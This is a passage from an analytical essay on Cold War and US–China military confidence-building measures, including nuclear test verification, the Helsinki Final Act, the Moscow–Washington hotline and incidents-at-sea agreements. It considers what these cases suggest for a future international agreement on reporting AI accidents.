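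American officials were less welcoming. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC complained that the administration would admit Soviet seismologists to the proposed Nevada stations only if they first watched a demonstration of its preferred method for measuring yields. Soviet scientists reached Nevada two years later.

On 8 August 1986, a month after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credited its project with persuading several moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. But Congress dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit in October, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Congress did not impose a moratorium until 1992. Negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered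 into force.

van der Vink and Paine explain the delay by arguing that verification had never been the main obstacle. In their view, several American administrations wanted to keep developing new warheads and used technical doubts as a respectable reason to continue. Paine later worked for NRDC and had helped to promote the 1986 measure in Congress, so he was hardly neutral. If he and his co-author are right, however, the seismologists removed an argument against the ban while leaving the motive behind it intact. Negotiators of an AI agreement could find themselves in the same position, with a working method of verification and a government that still prefers not to be bound.

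Soviet domestic politics did more than the seismometers to end testing at Semipalatinsk. Two tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, and Kazakhs formed a mass movement to close the site. One of the movement's leaders won a seat in the new Soviet legislature. The last explosion there was that October. Soviet citizens could organize this way only because the system had already begun to open, so in this case political liberalization advanced arms control, not the reverse.

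The project led to further cooperation. In 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress to see a radar near Krasnoyarsk that Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to dismantle the radar. In July 1989 scientists from both countries used radiation detectors to find a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, after which Velikhov brought Americans to a closed city that produced plutonium. This is probably the closest the Cold War came to Haas's spillover, with a small group of people using each success to propose the next project. Velikhov could arrange these visits because Gorbachev backed him.

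### Scientists or economic decline

In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista finds that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defences in the 1980s. The Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but a scientist who won over the leader could see his advice carried out. After 1989 these scientists were freer to promote their ideas but less effective, on his account partly because liberal reform had reduced the concentration of power on which their influence depended.

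It is also uncertain how much persuading Gorbachev needed. Von Hippel (2013) notes that Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust", which already wanted to end the arms race. The scientists may have done more to show Gorbachev how to end it than to convince him that he should.

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2000) emphasize economics. They show that Soviet growth slowed from 1960 and worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade to 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, although the Soviet economy had never exceeded 57 percent of the American one even on the CIA's generous estimates. Meanwhile, Western companies were spreading the cost of new technology through joint ventures and foreign investment, from which the Soviet Union was largely cut off. Without access to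 Western firms, it could not hope to keep up in computing or electronics, and therefore in modern weapons. It needed better relations with the West to get that access.

They argue that the new ideas were largely a response to these pressures, and that models which treat ideas as an independent cause overstate their influence. They do not claim that ideas were irrelevant.

Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence comes from Soviet hard-liners, who felt the same economic pressure but had little sympathy for Western-minded intellectuals. Several of them, including Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov, supported opening to the world economy. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev told the American secretary of state in 1987 that his country was "in trouble" and could not continue in isolation. If people whom the scientists had never persuaded reached the same conclusion, persuasion was probably not necessary for the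 broad change of course. Critics have disputed whether the hard-liners had any real alternative, and Brooks and Wohlforth replied at length in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*.

Evidence about timing could help separate the two explanations. Brooks and Wohlforth hold that top Soviet leaders began to worry about decline only in the early 1980s, a claim Trachtenberg examines closely in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. If Politburo records showed that leaders understood the problem by the mid-1970s and still chose to expand abroad, decline alone would not explain why Gorbachev behaved differently.

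Another way to test the two explanations is to examine decisions on which their predictions differ. The Soviet response to Reagan's missile defence plan is a poor test. Velikhov's colleagues recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a rival system, but a government short of money might have chosen those anyway. The nuclear testing moratorium is better, because stopping tests saved little money and Gorbachev repeatedly extended it while the United States kept testing. Minutes showing that he extended it on scientists' advice, over military objections, would support Evangelista's explanation.

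The most reasonable reading for now is that economic decline made Soviet leaders want relief from the arms race and that scientists influenced how they sought it. Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain Soviet foreign policy, and Evangelista's cases concern weapons, so neither argument does much to explain why Gorbachev also freed political prisoners and allowed contested elections. Cuba and North Korea suffered severe economic crises in the 1990s without doing either, which suggests that decline alone is not a sufficient explanation. Evangelista himself warns against applying the Soviet experience directly to China, whose economy has been growing relative to the American one.

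### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act is more likely to have affected Soviet domestic politics. The Soviet Union had sought a European security conference since the 1950s, mainly to secure recognition of the borders left by the Second World War, including the division of Germany. It also wanted more trade and technology. After more than two years of negotiation, 35 states signed the Final Act, a political commitment rather than a treaty, on 1 August 1975.

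The Soviet Union got the clause it wanted in the Final Act, on the inviolability of frontiers. In return it accepted a principle on respect for human rights, including "freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief", which also confirmed individuals' right to know and act upon their rights. Another part of the text covered family reunification, travel, information and working conditions for journalists. A separate principle barred intervention in a state's internal affairs, and LeBlanc (2002) recalls that most observers expected it to prevail whenever it conflicted with the human rights principle. Soviet newspapers printed the whole document.

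In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record Soviet violations of the Final Act's human rights provisions and report them to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77.

Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communist rule. The Act gave scattered opponents a common platform, and a demand that the state keep its own promise was harder to dismiss as treason. Their reports reached Western parliaments and journalists, who pressed their governments to raise the cases. The signatories had also agreed to hold review meetings, first in Belgrade and then in Madrid and Vienna, so Soviet diplomats had to answer for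 named prisoners in front of other states. Communist governments had to choose between tolerating some dissent and losing trade and prestige by repressing it. Over time, Thomas argues, this undermined one-party rule and influenced Gorbachev's reforms.

For several years the Soviet government chose repression. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Anatoly Shcharansky, another founder, received 13 years. By September 1982 so few members remained free that the Moscow group disbanded. Another founder, Anatoly Marchenko, died in prison in December 1986. The norms had not protected the people who invoked them, and their situation improved substantially only after Gorbachev changed policy, partly for the economic reasons Brooks and Wohlforth describe. Thomas's argument is stronger for Poland and Czechoslovakia, where opposition networks survived and their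 leaders entered government in 1989. But Romania had signed the same text and had little organized opposition, so the Final Act seems to have helped movements that already had some strength at home.

Even if Thomas is right, Helsinki is weak evidence for spillover, because the human rights provisions did not grow out of technical work. West European diplomats put them on the agenda, Soviet diplomats resisted them for months, and Moscow finally accepted them as one of the concessions it made to get the clause on frontiers. The Final Act had a separate chapter on economic, scientific and environmental cooperation, but the dissidents relied on the passages about rights.

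An agreement limited to reporting AI accidents would contain no such passages for anyone to cite. Western governments could openly ask to include them, as they did at Helsinki, but Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet collapse and would recognize the political risk of agreeing.

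## The Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The two superpowers also made agreements that required no change in either side's politics. In 1963 they set up a hotline for emergency communication between their leaders, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Both agreements outlasted the Soviet Union. They are probably the closest Cold War equivalents of an AI incident channel. For most of their history they have been examples of encapsulation, in which cooperation keeps working within its original limits.

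### The hotline

By the summer of 1962, American and Soviet plans for general disarmament both called for better communication between heads of government. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow would not separate the idea from the rest of its plan. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In December Washington proposed several measures against accidental war that the two sides could adopt one at a time, including a direct link. They signed an agreement on the link in Geneva the following June.

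The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is a few sentences long. Each government promised to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver any message promptly to its leader. The hotline was a teletype connection, not the red telephone people often picture, because a leader might misinterpret speech. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* gives the cable's route from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit served as a backup.

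An annex settled the practical details. The Americans would write in English and the Soviets in Russian, so each country gave the other four sets of machines that could print its language. The United States also sold Moscow four sets of encoding equipment. Each country prepared the keying tapes the other needed to decode its messages and delivered them through its own embassy. Neither country had to reveal the codes that protected its other communications.

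During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used the hotline to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet, which Moscow might otherwise have mistaken for intervention. The two governments used it again during the war of October 1973, but this did not prevent a confrontation in which Brezhnev threatened to act alone in the region and American forces went on worldwide alert.

Later agreements improved the equipment. In 1971 the two sides agreed to add two satellite circuits, one provided by each country, which began working in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could exchange maps and drawings, and since 2008 the hotline has been a secure computer link. The talks on fax machines opened in August 1983 and continued the following January, although a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in between. American politicians had also come to accept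 the hotline. The Republican platform of 1964 had complained that Kennedy opened a hotline to an enemy before opening one to any friend, but Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, proposed the fax machines.

### Collisions and mock attacks

The dangers at sea were more routine. David Winkler, a historian and former US Navy officer, wrote his dissertation on the naval agreement and much of its published history. His paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) describes how the Soviet Navy began operating far from home in the mid-1960s and following American aircraft carriers. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, blinded American crews with searchlights and steered dangerously close while planes were taking off or landing.

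American crews did similar things. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called these encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" and admitted that it took two to play. Soviet officials complained most about American jets that flew low over their cargo ships.

On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted the government to consider letting the navy fire in such cases. The Johnson administration instead proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and Moscow took two and a half years to accept.

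Winkler considers several reasons why Moscow finally agreed to talks in November 1970. An American diplomat in Moscow suspected that the Soviets wanted to repair relations after detaining an American general whose plane had landed in Soviet Armenia by mistake. Winkler thinks this explains only the timing, and he gives more weight to Soviet worries about their own captains. During the first round of talks, a senior Soviet officer told an American delegate that his navy had put men in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships and feared that some lacked the maturity and skill for the job. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown from two million deadweight tons after the Second World War to more than thirteen million, which gave Moscow more to lose. Finally, the Soviet navy ranked low among the country's armed services, and a direct relationship with the US Navy would raise its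 standing.

These are plausible motives, but most of the evidence for them is American. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, points out that Winkler talked or wrote to nearly every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources.

### The rules

The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Their main dispute was over a Soviet proposal to fix how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The Americans refused, partly because their navy relied on close approaches to gather intelligence and partly because they feared setting a precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea. The Soviets gave way, and Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev. The historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, found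 that Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances.

A summary by FAS lists the main rules. Ships must take steps to avoid collisions and must not interfere with the other navy's formations. They may follow each other to gather intelligence, but only from a distance that does not endanger or embarrass the ship they are watching. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.

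The two navies also agreed on a set of special signals so that captains could tell each other what they were about to do. If one side thought the other had broken the rules, it complained through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations led by naval officers met once a year to review incidents. The first review, in 1973, led to a protocol that banned simulated attacks on merchant and other nonmilitary ships.

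The Incidents at Sea Agreement barely covered submarines. Surface ships had to signal when submarines were exercising nearby, but no rule governed how submerged submarines followed each other, because both navies depended on keeping their submarines' positions secret. American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and again in 1993.

### Whether incidents became rarer

It is hard to tell how much the agreement reduced incidents because the available counts measure different things. In 1971 Die Zeit's *Moskau* reported more than 100 collisions or incidents since 1945. Bogart, reviewing *Incidents at Sea*, summarizes the longer list in Winkler's book as about 250 hostile encounters between American forces and those of the Soviet Union or its clients from 1945 to 1972, and more than 300 since then.

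The average fell from roughly nine incidents a year to seven, even though the later total is higher, because that total covers about 44 years instead of 27. The later total also includes incidents with China's navy. The comparison is unreliable, however. The early total includes Soviet shootdowns of American reconnaissance planes, mostly in the 1950s, and satellites had begun to replace the most dangerous flights well before 1972. The Russian navy also shrank after 1991, which would have reduced the number of encounters with or without the agreement. On the other hand, once there was an annual meeting to discuss incidents, officers had more reason to record minor ones.

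Testimony from people who managed the fleets is probably better evidence. FAS reports that John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than before the agreement. Lehman was building up the US Navy to confront the Soviet one, so he had little reason to flatter the Soviets. Winkler also finds that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade.

### From Afghanistan to the Black Sea

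The first serious threat to the annual reviews came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the American landing ship *Harlan County* eight times, by the US Navy's count, while it was in the Barents Sea to observe a Soviet exercise. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May, while Pentagon officials considered moving it to a neutral city. A legal adviser argued against postponement, warning that Moscow might call it a breach of the agreement and adding that the review was the proper place to complain about the harassment.

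The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the city. Their hosts took offence and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The discussions themselves remained cordial.

In September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage of the downed Korean airliner. Washington protested through the procedure in the agreement, and the interference stopped. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes an American admiral who found the Soviet delegation at the next review anxious to restore confidence.

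In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. The US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, postponed that year's naval review from May to November. The wider rivalry had disrupted naval cooperation over a killing unrelated to ships, but the delay lasted only six months. Winkler notes in a December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the naval meetings continued while the two countries had suspended all their other military contacts.

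The 1972 rules applied only on the high seas, so they did not cover the Black Sea collisions of February 1988. Two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross such waters if they do not threaten the coastal state. Soviet ships rammed both of them. The naval officers still discussed the collisions at that summer's review. According to McKinney, when a Soviet admiral called the American operations needlessly provocative, his American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and advised Washington to back off.

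In September 1989 the two governments settled their dispute over innocent passage at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Moscow recognized the right, and Washington indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate it in the disputed waters. The naval review had let officers raise a problem outside their mandate, which is a small example of spillover. But relations were improving quickly by then, and the two governments might have reached the same bargain without Mustin's advice.

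### Russia's wars and the missing reviews

The agreement passed to Russia after 1991, and its record has worsened since the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. Standing orders require American captains to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and Moss asks at what point a low, fast pass would count as such intent.

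Even so, the officers kept meeting after Congress restricted cooperation with the Russian military because of Ukraine, although Moss mentions that the reviews have had breaks of several years. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records a meeting in Moscow in June 2016, and delegations then met every summer until 2019. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) announced the next one, on 25 May 2021.

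Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Россия и США обсудили предотвращение инцидентов в открытом море и в воздухе* (2021) reported that the Russian defence ministry planned another round of consultations for 2022. Russia then launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, March 2023) still gave May 2021 as the date of the most recent consultation, and neither navy appears to have announced one since.

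The agreement seems to remain in force. In December 2023 Winkler described it as still in place, and neither government is known to have withdrawn. In February 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication* reported that the two countries would restore contacts suspended since the autumn of 2021. That could make it easier to revive the naval reviews. For now, the rules remain without the meetings that used to enforce them, which is a partial spillback after almost half a century of encapsulation.

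### Why it lasted so long

In his 1985 article "A Quiet Success for Arms Control", the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones explains the agreement's success much as Winkler does. Both navies wanted to avoid accidents, and their officers could handle complaints professionally and out of public view.

Naval officers ran the agreement themselves, which the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers one reason it succeeded. They knew the work, some of them might later have to follow the rules at sea, and they got to know one another. When the Soviet delegation arrived in Washington for the first review without its luggage, which had missed a connecting flight, Vice Admiral John Weinel told his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. Friendly relations helped, and the Soviet Navy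 also had an institutional reason to protect the agreement, because no other Soviet service had its own relationship with its American counterpart.

Secrecy made it easier to admit fault at the reviews. The US Navy stamped papers it planned to discuss there "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral concede that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The admiral could hardly have said this in front of reporters. In June 2021, journalists were aboard a British destroyer when it sailed close to Crimea and met Russian ships and aircraft. Britain had its own incidents agreement with Russia, but Anthony and colleagues point out that the two navies could have discussed the encounter confidentially only if the journalists had agreed not to report what they saw.

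Both navies were also vulnerable, because each had expensive ships within reach of the other's and each could answer harassment in kind. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained at a review about a form of Soviet harassment, it stopped. When the Soviets complained about how American fighters intercepted their bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. Captains could usually see for themselves whether the other side was following the rules, whereas an accident inside a foreign AI laboratory would be much harder to observe.

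Finally, the agreement required very little of either side. It did not limit the size of their fleets, require inspections or commit them to a view of human rights. A Soviet officer could admit that a pilot had flown recklessly without conceding anything about communism, and an American president could call the Soviet Union an evil empire and still send admirals to Moscow to discuss such incidents.

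The agreement had all of these features at once, so it is difficult to tell which mattered most. None of them made the meetings independent of politics. In 1980 and 1985 civilians at the Pentagon decided whether and when the American delegation would travel, and they could have stopped the reviews altogether. Similar provisions also did not guarantee the same record with China. Winkler notes that the United States and China put many of them into a 1998 agreement, but that Beijing has repeatedly broken off military contacts, usually over Taiwan.

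### Safer competition

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. In the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, the abstract of a talk based on American records of the negotiations, he argues that both governments cared less about removing a shared danger than about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other aims. In his view, the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" and did not ease tension.

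Much of the evidence supports him. The United States rejected fixed distances partly to protect its spying, and both navies went on following each other. The competition also grew. Mary Glantz, who spoke at the same 1996 colloquium as Winkler, counted 37 articles on naval subjects in the Soviet General Staff's confidential journal in the roughly eight years after 1972, compared with 33 in the previous fourteen. The articles increasingly discussed a fleet that could operate around the world. In the 1980s the United States expanded its navy to almost 600 ships. Arguably, safer encounters even made it easier for both sides to keep shadowing each other.

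Zhang's argument works well against the expectation that trust between officers will make their governments less hostile. It is weaker as a criticism of the agreement itself, because the negotiators were trying to stop a careless captain from starting a war, and they could do that without ending the rivalry.

### Copies and successors

Many other states copied the agreement. Britain signed a version with Moscow in 1986, Japan in 1993 and South Korea in 1994. Anthony and colleagues count 12 NATO members that have such agreements with Russia. Germany and Poland made one with each other, as did Indonesia and Malaysia in 2001, and in 1994 Arab states and Israel agreed on a text for the Middle East. These copies are evidence that the rules were useful, but they do not count as widening, because they applied the same rules to other navies without covering new subjects. When Britain and Russia revised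 their version in 2021, they adjusted safe distances to allow for modern weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union later widened their cooperation on military accidents. The 1973 protocol on merchant ships was a small step. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices of events such as missile launches. John Warner, who had led the American delegation in the incidents talks, promoted the centers as a senator, along with Senator Sam Nunn. In June 1989 the two countries signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which extended the approach of 1972 to all their armed forces. It covered troops or aircraft that strayed across a border, lasers that could injure people, interference with military communications, and behavior in areas of particular tension.

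The 1989 agreement covered more subjects than the naval agreement, and *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* treats the two as related models for managing tension between Washington and Moscow. But it came 17 years later. If the naval agreement had created strong pressure for similar rules on land, those rules would probably have appeared in the late 1970s or early 1980s, when the danger was greater. They appeared once Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and senior commanders on both sides were free to negotiate. These political changes gave the two sides an opportunity to use the naval agreement as a tested model.

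## Military channels between the United States and China

The United States and China have had an agreement on safety at sea since 1998. Its annual meetings are modeled on those of the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow, but they have been much less dependable. During the Cold War, the worst interruption to the US-Soviet meetings was a six-month postponement. China has broken off its talks with the Pentagon several times, most recently for about 20 months.

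### The 1998 agreement

Politics had interrupted military contacts before the agreement existed, and not only on China's side. Washington suspended them in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015) recounts. After the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the Clinton administration proposed rules for ships similar to those of the Cold War. According to Watching America's *US Return to Asia* (2012), a translated article, disputes over trade, human rights and Taiwan stalled the proposal until President Jiang Zemin visited the United States in 1997.

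Defence ministers William Cohen and Chi Haotian signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The full text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998). Delegations led by an admiral or general meet once a year for two or three days, with the countries taking turns as host. Experts can meet in working groups, and the two sides can agree to hold a special meeting about a particular problem. The details of the talks are confidential. These arrangements resemble the 1972 model.

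The 1998 text has no rules for the ships and aircraft themselves, and no special signals for captains. It only suggests subjects for delegates to discuss, such as how ships should communicate when they meet, and both sides must approve the agenda. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, found that the two sides expected different things from such a vague agreement. The Americans mainly wanted procedures to keep ships and aircraft out of each other's way, while the Chinese wanted to raise wider political and military issues.

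The agreement also had a lower status than the 1972 agreement, because it was between two defence ministries rather than two governments. Winkler, who consulted for the American delegation, suggests in his U.S. Naval Institute article that a single ministry's signature carries little weight with the rest of the Chinese government.

Winkler also explains that the title does not mention "incidents at sea" because the American delegation felt the phrase's Cold War associations did not suit the relationship it hoped to have with China. Beijing probably did not mind, since Chinese officials often complain about Cold War thinking in Washington. The South China Morning Post's *Cold shoulder for cold war sensitivities* pokes fun at this sensitivity.

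### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan and collided with it. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield, and China held them for 11 days. The American Foreign Policy Council reports that, according to the US government, senior Chinese officials did not return its calls, and that the American ambassador waited 12 hours to see anyone from the foreign ministry.

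Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concluded that the 1998 agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. The Chinese pilot had made hand signals that the Americans did not understand. Griffiths thought a fuller agreement could have given the pilots shared radio frequencies, call signs and codes, and given the two headquarters a way to exchange urgent messages. But he accepted that good airmanship and existing procedures would have been enough to avoid the collision.

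The agreement was more useful afterwards. China and the United States suspended most military contacts for over a year, and the Congressional Research Service (2005) shows that the Pentagon was itself in no hurry to resume them. Yet the two sides held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam in September 2001 and a working group meeting in Beijing that December. They met again in Shanghai the following April, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) described the atmosphere there as professional and cooperative.

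Redden and Saunders doubt that better rules would have solved the underlying problem. Ships already have international regulations for avoiding collisions, and Chinese pilots intercept many American planes without incident. The problem is that the two governments disagree about what foreign forces may do in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States considers surveillance there legal and routine, while China considers it hostile and illegal and sometimes harasses the ships and planes that carry it out.

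On this view, the danger is useful to China because Washington may send fewer patrols if each one risks a collision. Redden and Saunders compare this to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side pressures the other by making an accident more likely. They quote a Chinese officer who told Americans that his side cared about its people's safety but cared about national security more. If China is using the risk of accidents as a deterrent, appeals to safety will not persuade it.

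### American objections to firmer rules

For years Washington also resisted a closer copy of the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, gives the American case against one in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012).

One of Pedrozo's objections was that an incidents agreement would give China's navy the kind of prestige that the Soviet Navy had gained from the 1972 agreement. He thought the Soviets had at least earned it with a fleet that operated around the world. China's navy had no aircraft carriers in service when he wrote, while the United States had 11. He argued that an agreement would force the US Navy to treat the Chinese navy as an equal, and that the prestige might help Chinese admirals win a larger share of the defence budget.

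This objection is weaker now, because China has built more warships than the United States has, without the prestige of an incidents agreement. Pedrozo's other objections have held up better. He pointed out that much of the harassment came from vessels outside the navy, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. In March 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the American ship. He also expected Beijing to use any negotiation to demand fixed distances between the two sides' forces, as Moscow had, and then to push for fewer patrols.

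In 2014 the United States and China agreed on firmer rules. In April, 21 Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese navies, reaffirmed a shared code of signals for unplanned encounters. In November the two defence ministers signed rules of behaviour that discouraged simulated attacks, and a section on encounters between aircraft followed in 2015. Foggo (2023), the admiral who represented the US Navy in the talks, recalls that the delegations got stuck on whether to say "rules" or "standards". His Chinese counterpart, Rear Admiral Li Ji, then invited him to breakfast and told him that only the two presidents should decide to go to war, not someone on a ship's bridge or in a cockpit.

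This modestly widened cooperation from meetings about safety to rules of conduct, and gave the two countries most of what the 1998 agreement had lacked. But dangerous encounters continued. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer crossed within about 150 yards of the bow of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait. Foggo thought this violated the rules he had helped negotiate. The record since 2014 supports Redden and Saunders's earlier argument that the main problem was China's motives, not the wording of agreements.

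### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that China suspended crisis communications during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after the Hainan collision. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not join the annual maritime meeting, scheduled as a teleconference. The 1998 agreement requires written notice from a side that cannot take part, but according to The Diplomat (2020), the Chinese apparently gave no warning and left the Americans waiting. The Chinese navy said the United States had tried to impose its own agenda.

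The widest break came in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as part of China and treated her visit as a violation of its sovereignty. Three days after she arrived, China's foreign ministry listed eight measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. It also suspended cooperation on the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, narcotics and climate change.

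The last five subjects had nothing to do with Taiwan but, as The Diplomat (2022) pointed out, the Biden administration cared about them a great deal. This is a clear case of capture by rivalry. Beijing suspended the drug and climate talks because Washington would miss them, not because of any complaint about how they were going.

### The call after the balloon

The August 2022 list did not include the telephone line between the two defence ministries. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

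At a Senate hearing the following week, the Pentagon official Ely Ratner accused China of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States (Fortune, 2023). That June, China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin at a conference in Singapore. Li had been under US sanctions since 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons.

Xi Jinping agreed to reopen the military channels when he met Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which summarizes a Hong Kong newspaper's report. They kept meeting after Donald Trump returned to office and through the trade dispute of 2025.

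The talks were regular in 2026. A working group met in Hawaii in late May, soon after Trump visited Beijing, and a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The annual meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Delegates reviewed how both sides had followed the rules of behaviour and set topics for 2027. According to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the navy said the meeting was meant to carry out what the two leaders had agreed. The restored talks have so far depended on fairly good relations between the two presidents and have not faced a shock like Pelosi's visit.

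### What each government wants from a channel

American officials generally argue that military channels are most useful when relations are worst, because a misunderstanding is most dangerous when each side suspects the other of planning an attack. Officials in the Biden administration called such channels "guardrails". Stephen Young, an American diplomat who had worked in Moscow during the Cold War, urged Beijing not to let military contacts become "hostage to extraneous matters".

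Beijing tends to treat military talks as a result of good relations, so continuing them after an insult would suggest that the insult did not matter. It also has a more practical objection, which is that most encounters between the two militaries happen near China, so rules that make them safer mainly benefit the United States. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says that the Chinese military does not want to make it easier for Americans to fly patrols over the South China Sea. A reliable crisis line would make those patrols less risky and could make them seem normal.

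Most descriptions of the Chinese view come from Americans, but China's public statements are consistent with them. After the Hawaii meeting in May 2026, Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) reported a Chinese military statement that both praised communication between the two forces and condemned "close-in reconnaissance".

By 1972 the Soviet Union was operating its own spy ships off the American coasts, so it had much to gain from rules that protected surveillance by both sides. Washington and Moscow also both feared that a collision could lead to nuclear war. Redden and Saunders found that Chinese leaders, by contrast, considered the risk of escalation limited and manageable. The researchers thought China's interests might change over the next 10 to 15 years as its navy operated farther from home. That period is nearly over, and the Chinese navy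 now sails much farther, but China still objects to American surveillance.

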